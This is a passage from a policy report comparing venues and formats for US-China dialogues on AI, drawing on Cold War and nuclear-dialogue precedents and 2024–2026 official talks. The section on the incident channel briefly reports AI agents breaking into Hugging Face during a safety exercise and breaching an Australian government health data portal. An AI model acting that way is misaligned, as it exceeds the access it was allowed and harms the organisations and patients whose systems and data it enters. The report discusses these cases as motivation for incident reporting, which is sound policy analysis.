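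Long-standing members also have an advantage over newcomers, because they remember what the other side said two years ago and which ideas have already failed. A side that keeps changing its delegation loses that memory. American experts who join the government may become useful contacts, but they can no longer take part as outsiders.

Poor attendance may be a form of protest. Maoz suggests that the Arab teachers may have arrived late and unprepared when the topics were neutral to punish the other side by refusing to cooperate. If one delegation becomes more junior from round to round, the convenor might ask whether its members still care about the agenda before concluding that they have lost interest in talking.

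Xu and Sun (2024) argue in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that more scientists and people from companies should attend, because foreign-policy and military experts will concentrate on geopolitics, while scientists can turn the discussion towards problems such as how to test a model. Sun Chenghao works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, so this is partly criticism from within. Their proposal would probably make the talks more useful, but it could also increase the American advantage, because the leading companies know most about technical questions. Also inviting engineers from Chinese companies would reduce that advantage, if they can get permission to travel.

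A chair from a third country can influence the talks through the agenda. In the workshops Rouhana describes in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, the third party designs the agenda and decides whether participants talk about their feelings, their stereotypes of each other or the political dispute itself. Maoz's findings suggest that this decision can favour one side even if the chair has no preference between them.

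The parties may not be looking for a neutral chair. Zartman and Touval (1985) found that parties to international conflicts accept a mediator because it can produce an attractive outcome. Part of the mediator's power comes from being able to shift its support from one side to the other. The chair of an unofficial dialogue has much less to offer than a government mediating a war, but can still call on a quiet participant, stop a long speech or decide which remarks go in the summary.

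### The countries that aren't invited

A dialogue that is fair to both sides can still be unfair to countries that aren't represented. Guest and Williams suggest that American and Chinese experts discuss how to stop dangerous AI from spreading to third countries while still sharing its benefits. An Indonesian or Kenyan official might reasonably ask who decides which systems are too dangerous for their country. With nobody from those countries present, the group might see the risk of a model being misused there but overlook what hospitals or farmers would lose without it.

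China officially holds that all countries should be able to take part in governing AI and share in its benefits. American policy in 2024 put more emphasis on partnerships with like-minded countries, and the new international network of AI safety institutes did not include China. The two sides therefore have different ideas about which other countries to invite to the talks. Adding Britain, Canada and Japan may make the Chinese feel outnumbered, while adding Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan may get Chinese complaints about access to technology a more sympathetic hearing.

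Defenders of two-sided talks usually argue that they move faster and include the countries that matter most. Siddiqui and colleagues say that the United States and China together account for most of the world's progress in AI. With fewer participants, there are fewer positions to reconcile, and experts can discuss a weakness in their own country's systems without delegations from third countries listening.

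Talks between fewer countries may not reach agreement faster. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue took about five years to report agreement on a few general points, while the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments endorsed a declaration on AI risks at a single summit in 2023. That declaration didn't commit anyone to anything very specific, and defining an autonomous weapon is much harder, so the comparison isn't a fair test, but it suggests that the difficulty of the subject can matter more than the number of countries.

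Some subjects also need only two sides. If American and Chinese experts are working out how their militaries should report an AI accident to each other, a large group would probably slow them down. But they should invite some of the likely buyers if they are discussing who may buy advanced models.

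## What did earlier dialogues between rivals show?

Most of the best-known unofficial dialogues between rivals did not depend on neutral ground. American and Soviet citizens took turns hosting each other for three decades, and American and Chinese nuclear experts did much the same for 15 years. The talks' effect on what governments did is harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from people who took part.

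| Dialogue | Where it met | Who took part | Balance between the sides | Best-supported result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash (from 1957) | Many countries, including both superpowers | Scientists, as individuals | Soviet scientists closer to their government | Helped change Soviet thinking on missile defence | The treaty might have happened anyway |
| Dartmouth (from 1960) | Mostly the US and the Soviet Union in turn | Prominent citizens, later policy specialists | Soviet participants less free to criticise their government | Contact continued through crises | Little sign of a direct effect on policy |
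| Seismic monitoring (1986) | Near both countries' nuclear test sites | Seismologists | Moscow helped; Washington was reluctant | American instruments on Soviet soil | Soviet policy was already changing |
| US-China nuclear dialogue (2004–2019) | Mostly Beijing and Hawaii in turn | Experts, and officials in a private capacity | The US paid and revealed more | Shared vocabulary and a better grasp of each other's strategy | It never led to official talks |
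| India-Pakistan dialogues (from 1991) | Each other's territory, or third countries | Former diplomats and officers, scholars | India the larger power and warier of outside convenors | Contact when official talks stopped | Very little independent evidence |

### Pugwash

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto urging scientists to meet and discuss the dangers of the hydrogen bomb. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) explains that the scientists came as individuals and did not speak for their governments.

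The organisers had planned to hold the first meeting in India, but the Suez crisis prevented it. They met instead at the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's estate in Pugwash, Canada, because he offered to pay. Canada was not neutral, as it was a founding member of NATO, but the organisers came to worry more about Eaton. The American public increasingly saw his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet, and in the group's third year its leaders broke with him to protect their reputation for neutrality.

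Eaton also paid for the second conference, held in Lac-Beauport, Canada, in April 1958. A private Austrian foundation then covered most of the cost of the third and fourth, held in Austria in September 1958 and in 1959. Austria was neutral, and its government wanted it to become a centre of nuclear diplomacy. The scientists then met in Moscow in 1960 and in Vermont in 1961. During the 1960s the host country's academy of sciences usually paid. According to Kraft and colleagues, this made the finances more stable but gave the meetings a political side, since in several countries the academy was also the scientists' link to the government.

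From 1958, the committee that chose the venues, topics and participants had equal numbers of American, Soviet and British members. But the scientists were not equally independent of their governments. Guest and colleagues note that the Soviet participants had closer ties to theirs than the Americans did. China's government controlled its delegation so tightly that this broke the group's rule that participants attend as individuals.

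The Americans weren't entirely free either. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista recalls in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that some kept in close touch with the White House, partly because this made foreign scientists take them more seriously. In the early 1960s the State Department also barred advisers to the US arms control agency from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

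Pugwash's supporters most often credit it with two treaties. The first is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A complete ban stalled mainly because the Americans wanted inspectors to check suspicious tremors on Soviet territory, which Moscow regarded as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations that would reduce the need for inspections. That December Khrushchev offered to accept a few such stations, apparently taking up the scientists' idea.

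However, the two governments could not agree on how many inspections they would still need, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and did without the stations. Pugwash may have helped to keep the subject under discussion, but its best-known proposal isn't in the treaty. Evangelista makes a broader case for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). A favourable review of the book in *Physics Today* praises its detailed account of how Khrushchev's position on testing developed, and notes that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

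### The case of missile defence

The second treaty, signed in 1972, limited defences against ballistic missiles. The argument for Pugwash's influence is stronger here because Soviet thinking clearly changed. Missile defences can drive an arms race. If one country strikes first and destroys most of its rival's missiles, even a modest defence might stop the few that are left. The rival, fearing this, will build more missiles to be sure that some get through, and both countries end up spending more without being any safer. They may therefore be better off if both agree to remain vulnerable to retaliation.

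American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, but many of them were unconvinced. As late as 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected it when the US defence secretary made it to him in person. The scientists kept discussing it in a smaller Soviet-American group, which met after Pugwash conferences between 1961 and 1975 and also met in Moscow. According to the usual account, which the physicist Frank von Hippel gives in slides published by Pugwash (2025), the Americans persuaded the Soviet scientists, who persuaded their leaders.

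Evangelista found support for this account in Moscow's archives. In a 1972 report, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, traced six arms control agreements, including the one on missile defence, to Pugwash proposals. But as Evangelista and colleagues point out, Millionshchikov was trying to persuade the government to keep supporting the group, so he had good reason to overstate its influence. Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, argued in 1992 that American specialists had worked out the theory of arms control at home and then spread it to the Soviet Union. This fits Evangelista's account, but gives more credit to work the Americans had done before they met their Soviet counterparts.

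The Soviet leaders also needed an American government willing to give up its own missile defences, and Pugwash had little to do with that willingness. The US Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. According to von Hippel's slides, residents objected, and Congress began listening to scientists who thought the system would be too easy to defeat. By 1972 President Nixon had good reason to trade the American system for limits on the Soviet one.

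*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if the discussions had any effect, they were necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits and be enthusiastic about them. It considers the discussions probably unnecessary for the treaty itself, because the two governments might have negotiated something similar anyway.

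Most historians are similarly cautious. Kraft and colleagues, using a distinction from James Voorhees, think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, and may have influenced policy directly. Many of the relevant documents are still classified, and informal conversations leave few records.

Other summaries are more confident. British Pugwash (2025), one of the organisation's national groups, says Pugwash is "widely credited" with laying the foundations for several important treaties. In *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, Karnofsky (2019) introduced a review of research on Pugwash, which came out of a grant to the Urban Institute. By one account, the review found fairly strong evidence that Pugwash played a very important part in both treaties. But when Kraft and colleagues surveyed the field in 2018, Evangelista's book was the only in-depth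 study of the Soviet group's place in international politics. Several later endorsements may therefore rest on the same archival work.

### Taking turns: the Dartmouth Conferences

Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, helped start the Dartmouth Conferences, which first met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in October 1960. The second was in Crimea the next year, and the United States and the Soviet Union largely took turns hosting after that. American foundations paid for much of the American side. The early participants included writers, academics and business people, and later meetings drew more specialists in arms control and regional conflicts.

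The third conference opened in Massachusetts in October 1962, in the middle of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet delegates were in a country that might have been about to go to war with their own, and a neutral venue would surely have felt safer, but the participants decided to carry on. Cousins travelled to Moscow to see Khrushchev that December and again in April 1963, when they discussed the test ban and he reported back to President Kennedy. By then he was acting more as a back channel than as a participant in Track 2, so his part in the test ban is weak evidence about the conferences.

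The Soviet participants could rarely criticise their government in the formal sessions, while the Americans could criticise theirs freely. But several of the later Soviet participants worked at institutes that advised the leadership, so they had an audience in government that many of the Americans lacked.

The title of Voorhees's *Dialogue Sustained*, the main history of the conferences, fairly describes what they achieved. They continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and members of one working group went on to run a dialogue between the sides in Tajikistan's civil war. Government decisions that came from the conferences are much harder to find.

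### When home ground was the point

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed that each side would place seismic instruments near the other country's main nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan and Nevada. The work had to be done near the sites, so it could not have been carried out in Geneva. The Reagan administration had said that nobody could reliably verify a ban on underground tests. The scientists wanted to show that instruments close to the test sites could detect even small explosions.

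By that July, a private group had persuaded the Soviet Union to open up a secret military area in Kazakhstan, and American seismologists had equipment running there. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous year and was trying to get the United States to do the same, so it had a clear interest in welcoming them. The US government had no such interest, and Soviet scientists had trouble getting visas to set up their half of the experiment in Nevada.

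When Soviet testing resumed in early 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. They could still measure background noise and how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which seismologists need to know to estimate the smallest test the instruments could detect.

The experiment showed that Moscow would now accept foreign monitoring on its soil, after refusing most forms of it for decades. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles included extensive on-site inspections. But Mikhail Gorbachev was already opening up the country, and he might have accepted the inspections even without the seismologists' work. The seismologists' agreement may have been an early sign of the new policy as much as a cause of it. It also did not end nuclear testing quickly, and the United States continued to test until 1992.

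If AI experts ever want to test ways of checking what a data centre is used for, they will face much the same problem. They could design the method in a third country, but someone would eventually have to let a rival's specialists near the machines.

### American and Chinese nuclear experts

The US-China nuclear dialogue is the closest precedent for the AI talks because it involved the same two countries and some of the same institutions. It is also unusually well documented. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, counts 22 meetings between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii, although Santoro and Gromoll record one 2017 session in Washington. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the dialogue, or roughly $230,000 a meeting.

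Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who attended most of the sessions, thinks the dialogue worked best when it moved between Beijing and Hawaii. Beijing was the formal venue, and attendance there grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80. The Chinese organisers could bring in people from across the country's nuclear establishment and take the Americans to meet senior generals and diplomats. Hawaii was more relaxed and had a higher proportion of academics, who sometimes worked through imaginary crises. Both delegations arrived there jet-lagged, so Hawaii offered some of the benefits of a third country even though it is American territory.

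Progress was slow everywhere. In the early years of the US-China talks, the Chinese participants mostly read out prepared points. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took three to five years for the two sides to trust each other enough for candid side conversations, and four or five to agree on what basic terms meant. For example, the Chinese objected to the word "deterrence" because it suggested blackmail to them, and they looked alarmed when an American said the United States wanted to strengthen deterrence.

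Officers from China's missile force stayed away from the talks at first. Later they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually they joined the table and presented papers. Small groups and role-playing helped the Chinese participants speak more freely, and in the late 2000s they began to disagree with each other in front of the Americans. A dialogue that met only two or three times probably could not have got that far, wherever it was held.

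In one exchange, the Americans learned why China objected to US missile defences. They had long assured the Chinese that the defences weren't aimed at China, since they could never stop a large attack. The Chinese replied that they weren't planning a large attack. Their policy was to use nuclear weapons only after suffering a nuclear strike, so they would have to retaliate with the few missiles that survived, and a small defence might stop those. American scientists had once made a similar argument to the Soviets. The American experts understood the Chinese argument, but Roberts says US policy did not change.

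Each side had some reason to think that the other was gaining more. The Americans revealed far more about their forces and plans than the Chinese did. Santoro and Gromoll argue that China could have read most of this in public documents, whereas the Americans had few other ways to learn what Chinese officers thought. They call the dialogue a "win-win", though Santoro helped to organise it. Roberts reports that some American experts still think China gained more, partly because it learned to criticise US policy more effectively.

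### Why the dialogue stopped

The American side always wanted the dialogue to lead to official talks on nuclear weapons, and it never did. After the Obama administration proposed official talks, the Chinese experts seem to have unanimously advised accepting, but the Communist Party rejected their advice. One Chinese participant told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

The dialogue's success may have made official talks less likely. After years of American requests for official talks, the Chinese began to say these were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. The Americans tried to make the unofficial talks a less comfortable substitute. In 2010, for instance, they offered a detailed briefing on the new US nuclear strategy, but only in an official setting, and China declined. Washington also warned for several years that it might withdraw its support.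 It finally did so partly because officials felt they had to make good on the threat.

The retired Chinese general Yao Yunzhu gives a different account of the ending in the collection edited by Roberts. She says that China postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting because of US sanctions on a Chinese military department and its head. She adds that visas had become harder to get and that several participants had been harassed at American airports, which made people less keen to go. Roberts mentions that the Chinese organisers were finding it harder to get approval for a meeting in Beijing. Because the two countries took turns hosting, each government could easily block half of the meetings.

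But a meeting in China was possible. Academics from the two countries met in Beijing in the autumn of 2019, without officials. Pugwash (2019) also reports on an arms control meeting in Shanghai, where some participants thought relations were at their lowest point in almost 50 years. The Chinese authorities may have found a purely academic meeting easier to approve than one the Pentagon was paying for.

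Roberts considers the dialogue a success that exceeded expectations, though he admits that it produced neither official talks nor a shared view of how to reduce the risks. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, is more doubtful. He complains that both sides spent most of their time explaining their positions and very little narrowing their differences, except occasionally in exercises. He concludes that nobody can know whether the meetings were small steps towards official talks or only talk. By then, researchers had found evidence that China was rapidly expanding its nuclear forces, which 15 years of discussion had evidently not prevented.

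The United States and China resumed semi-official nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024. Two American participants quoted by Reuters said the Chinese representatives told them that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan (Dawn, *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan*, 2024). The State Department said such meetings can't replace formal talks (The Express Tribune, *US confirms informal nuclear talks with China*, 2024).

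### India and Pakistan

Indian and Pakistani experts have met both at home and in third countries, which allows a rough comparison of venues. The Neemrana dialogue began in 1991 at a fort in the Indian state of Rajasthan, with American financial support, and later meetings moved between the two countries. It brought together retired diplomats and officers, along with academics. The Chaophraya Dialogue started after the 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai and has met mostly in Thailand. The Ottawa Dialogue, which concentrates on nuclear risks, also meets largely in third countries. Its head, Peter Jones, wrote a handbook on Track 2 that supplied much of the advice on venues that AI organisers now receive.

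Meeting in a third country mainly saves participants from needing a visa for the rival's territory. India and Pakistan have both made such visas hard to get, especially after attacks or military clashes, when a dialogue might be most useful. Participants also avoid a hostile press in the rival country. The Neemrana group was more exposed to these problems, and it had not met for some time before it gathered in Islamabad in 2018.

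Meeting abroad adds expense and tends to involve a foreign convenor. India has insisted since the 1970s that it and Pakistan should settle their disputes without outsiders, while Pakistan has often asked for international involvement. The Indian government may therefore see such a meeting as a small concession to Pakistan, even if it seems even-handed to a convenor in Ottawa.

The outcomes are hard to compare because the three dialogues have had different members and subjects. Niaz Naik, a former head of Pakistan's foreign ministry who took part in Neemrana, carried messages between the two governments during their 1999 conflict over Kargil. The dialogue had kept him in touch with influential Indians, but his government might well have chosen him as a messenger anyway. Santoro, in *Asia-Pacific Strategic Nuclear Policy Dialogues 2*, judges that efforts to start a nuclear policy dialogue between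 India and Pakistan have failed. If that is right, the change of venue has helped experts keep meeting but has not brought their governments much closer to talking.

### Was neutral ground necessary?

Neutral ground was probably most useful to Pugwash at the beginning. American law in the 1950s made it difficult for communists to enter the United States, and Western scientists who went to Moscow risked looking like Soviet sympathisers. Meeting in Canada and Austria let the group build a reputation, after which it could meet in either superpower. The discussions that are supposed to have changed Soviet policy took place in several countries, including the Soviet Union.

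The Dartmouth Conferences managed without this preparation. They began in the United States a few months after the Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane, and both governments were willing to let people in. The US-China nuclear dialogue also began in one of the two countries. In both cases the rivals took turns hosting, so neither shows that a dialogue can thrive when one country always hosts. The recent AI meetings in Beijing and Shanghai may be closer to that situation.

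Famous cases can also mislead, because dialogues that failed over the venue leave few records. The India-Pakistan dialogues help correct for this by showing what can happen when each country regularly keeps the other's citizens out. If the United States and China did the same, organisers of AI talks might have to hold them in a third country.

The venue doesn't explain why some dialogues influenced policy and others didn't. Soviet experts came to agree with the Americans on missile defence, and many Chinese experts came to agree with them on the need for official talks. Both groups had met the Americans in their own countries as well as abroad, and both had connections to their leaders. But only the Soviet leaders took their experts' advice, at a time when a treaty suited them for other reasons.

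Even long and friendly contact between experts may do little good if relations between their governments break down. Santoro observes that decades of meetings between American and Russian nuclear specialists neither prevented nor limited the collapse in relations between their countries. He thinks unofficial talks are most useful when they help prepare for official ones. The American sponsors of the Chinese dialogue agreed, but when they ended it they lost what was then almost their only regular way of discussing nuclear weapons with China.

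## What other arrangements exist?

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. In 2026 they met in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen instead, and agreed on more, at least on paper. Organisers of unofficial talks also have several alternatives to flying two delegations to a third country, though none is better in every respect.

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva talks when they met in San Francisco the year before. The delegations met behind closed doors, and the two governments gave different accounts afterwards. Keaten and Chan report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the US National Security Council called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said its envoys had raised the misuse of AI by China and others. Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions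 and pressure" on Chinese AI.

These statements fit Ryan Hass's view, in the Brookings podcast, that the talks were "shambolic" because the two governments had not done the diplomatic groundwork. Hass had left government years earlier and was judging from outside. But if one delegation came to discuss misuse and the other to complain about American restrictions, meeting in a neutral city could do little to help.

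The official US-China talks had no second round. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing, attributes this mainly to who ran them. A White House technology official and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Neither team came from a body that could test or regulate advanced models, and the channel lapsed when the US administration changed. But the new administration might have dropped a Biden project whoever had run it. The talks may still have done some good, since the two presidents issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons six months later.

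### Beijing, New York and Washington

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Concordia AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks and wanted them to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider purpose, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off". At first only Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit. Asia Society took Washington's silence as an early sign that the American bureaucracy was less prepared for the talks.

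The talks began in September, more than two months after the end of the period Bessent had given. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, and that the American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The two countries had already discussed AI outside those consultations, in Geneva two years earlier.

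Putting AI under the trade talks gives it a senior sponsor on each side. But Asia Society points out that the Treasury doesn't normally have a major role in AI, and that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. The arrangement also ties AI to tariffs, so a dispute over soybeans could interrupt a discussion of model testing even if neither government had a complaint about that discussion.

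Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September and agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows that their governments described the AI terms slightly differently. The table also includes what each side said after the leaders met in Shenzhen in November.

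| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent on television | AI always under human control, according to the official readout |

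"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". In most AI research, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. A Chinese official who took the American wording literally could conclude that the channel excluded the systems that are causing incidents now. Washington almost certainly doesn't mean this, but the Brookings and Tsinghua teams spent years on misunderstandings like this.

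The September readouts also differ in emphasis. The Chinese government said the two countries would jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks quotes no similar statement about human control from the American readout.

### Shenzhen, and what was due to follow

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

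These versions differ greatly. A single drone that picks its own target would break the first promise, but it might not break the second, because one strike isn't a major operation. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so nobody can check its wording. Xi's remarks on human control in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) are about AI in general and don't mention the military. It is safer to treat the military promise as Bessent's account of a conversation until Beijing confirms it or someone writes it down.

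Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the AI dialogue, but the two governments had also promised a separate exchange in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, says both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as set for that month, so the leaders' conversation five days earlier does not seem to have been the promised exchange. Neither report confirms that the exchange took place.

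Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, they still had to finalise some tariff cuts and decide what to do about the tariff truce. The report doesn't mention any plan to discuss AI there.

China hosted APEC in 2026 and the United States hosted the G20, so their presidents had reasons unrelated to AI to visit each other. In a year when Peru and South Africa host those summits, the same talks would take place in third countries. These meetings therefore aren't evidence that the two governments have given up on neutral ground.

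### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical of these agreements, but neither government has published how it will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear what kind of incident would count. Two months later, an investor interviewed by AFP still asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent described the channel on 10 November but did not say whether it was running.

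Recent accidents show the need for a channel. Agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the next such agent got into patient records at a hospital in Chengdu, the breach would look like an American attack to Chinese investigators.

For a warning to reach Beijing in time, the American company would first have to notice what its agent had done and tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff. The warning would have to contain enough detail for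 the hospital to shut the agent out, but American officials would not want to reveal how the agent got in. Chinese officials would also have to believe that the intrusion was an accident. The channel can't guarantee that they will, although an early warning is more convincing than an explanation given after Beijing has found the agent.

Experts also disagree about what the channel is for. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include both research accidents and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that has launched a deliberate attack is unlikely to report it, so in such cases the channel would mainly let the victim demand an explanation.

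Some Chinese commentators want firmer rules than the Americans have offered. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for agreement on which events each side must report, how soon, and what happens if it fails to. It also calls for the two countries to agree first on what a "major risk" is.

War on the Rocks describes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes a rival's conduct easier to understand and lowers the risk of accidental conflict. Neither side faces a penalty for ignoring it, and neither can check that the other has complied. The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misreading events. In 1987 the two countries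 added permanent centres for exchanging information on nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents.

This history supports starting with a narrow channel and adding to it later. It also shows how easily a government can drop a voluntary measure. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. A government might abandon an AI channel in the same way, or leave it unanswered during a crisis over Taiwan.

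### Taking turns

The two sides could take turns hosting unofficial talks, as their leaders do. No AI dialogue with published locations has clearly done this, although the Dartmouth Conferences did it for decades. The best current example is an official one, the regular meetings between the American and Chinese militaries on safety at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. A separate military group on crisis communication met in Washington at the start of November.

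The military talks have an advantage over a scholars' meeting because the government issuing the visas also wants the visitors to come. A border officer in Honolulu is much less likely to turn back an invited admiral than a professor from Beijing. An unofficial group would therefore have to ask both governments for visa help before announcing the dates, which would make it somewhat less independent.

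Taking turns hosting would still let each side see where the other works. But if the American rounds kept being cancelled because of visa problems, the group would probably end up meeting only in China.

### Letting officials into the room

Track 1.5 talks shorten the route from an idea to a decision because some of the officials who will handle the idea are present. The main American-Chinese example is the nuclear dialogue held in Beijing and Hawaii. R. David Edelman compares unofficial talks with a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, to which he contributed for years. Experts in such groups look for common understandings, which their governments can adopt or ignore.

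In 2015 one of these UN groups, with members from the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary rules for how states should behave online, including that they should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. The next group ended in 2017 without agreeing on a report. Governments choose the members, so the groups are closer to official talks than most Track 1.5 meetings. Even so, they show that the presence of officials can give an agreement more weight but can also give governments more chances to block one.

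AI talks have a particular reason to include officials. Asia Society argues that in both the US and Chinese governments, the people who know how to test advanced models have little power, and those in power usually lack that expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing these models than any other part of the US government, but it can't stop a company from releasing one. China still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of its most advanced models. A Track 1.5 meeting could bring together a CAISI tester, a White House official and their Chinese counterparts without either government first having to decide which agency is in charge.

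Getting those people to come would be difficult. In April 2026 the White House pushed out a new head of CAISI after four days because of their previous work at Anthropic, and two months later officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. A CAISI employee might reasonably worry about how a trip to meet Chinese experts would look. Officials who do come may also say less than outsiders would, even if the organisers promise that everyone is attending in a personal capacity.

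### Meeting beside a conference

A large conference brings potential participants to the same city and gives them an ordinary reason to travel. Shanghai's World AI Conference is the most useful for this. In 2025 it drew more than 800 companies, and InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025) lists AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and former Google head Eric Schmidt among the speakers. IDAIS met in Shanghai just before the conference, and Concordia AI held its closed workshop on early warning the same month.

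An organiser who books a side room during a trade event in China can save on flights and invite Chinese engineers without their needing permission to leave the country. Foreign participants can say they are going to the event, which may be easier to explain at home than a trip to discuss security with Chinese experts.

The host can benefit too. During the 2025 conference, a Chinese deputy foreign minister gathered representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, Germany and South Korea, and proposed Shanghai as the seat of a new world body for AI. People may associate a closed meeting nearby with such a proposal, even though the two have no formal connection, especially if the meeting ends with a public call for international cooperation. Organisers could reduce this problem by publishing their statement a few weeks later, or by holding the next meeting beside a conference elsewhere.

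### Singapore as host

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a scientific meeting on AI safety, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They included people from leading American companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua. The meeting took place around the same time as a major machine-learning conference in the city, so many of the researchers had already made the trip.

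The meeting led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a published list of problems for scientists to work on. The list has three parts:

- Assessing risk, for example by testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.
- Developing systems that are trustworthy from the start, which includes specifying what they should do and checking that they do it.
- Controlling systems after release, by monitoring them and being able to step in when they misbehave.

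The idea is that if one layer fails, another may still catch the problem.

Research priorities are easier to agree on than rules. Rival companies and states can all gain from a better way to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, much as rival airlines gain from knowing why a plane crashed. Chinese and American scientists can support such research without accepting American chip controls or endorsing Beijing's plans for a world AI body.

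The drawback is that the text includes no requests to governments. It doesn't cover who should pay for the research or whether companies should share their results, and a developer could endorse all of it without changing any products. A group of 100 is also too large for much frank discussion. The list is more useful as a starting point for smaller groups, which could each work on one problem between meetings.

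Singapore has good reasons to host, since it has working relations with both countries and, as a small state, gains influence by hosting their meetings. However, it may be a less comfortable host for talks about computing power since the American chip rule of November 2026.

### The United Nations as host

Edelman and Xiao Qian described their dialogue on stage in Geneva in June 2026, at the conference held by the UN disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). The audience included people from many of the countries that such dialogues leave out, and Edelman noticed a good deal of anxiety among them about where US-China relations were heading.

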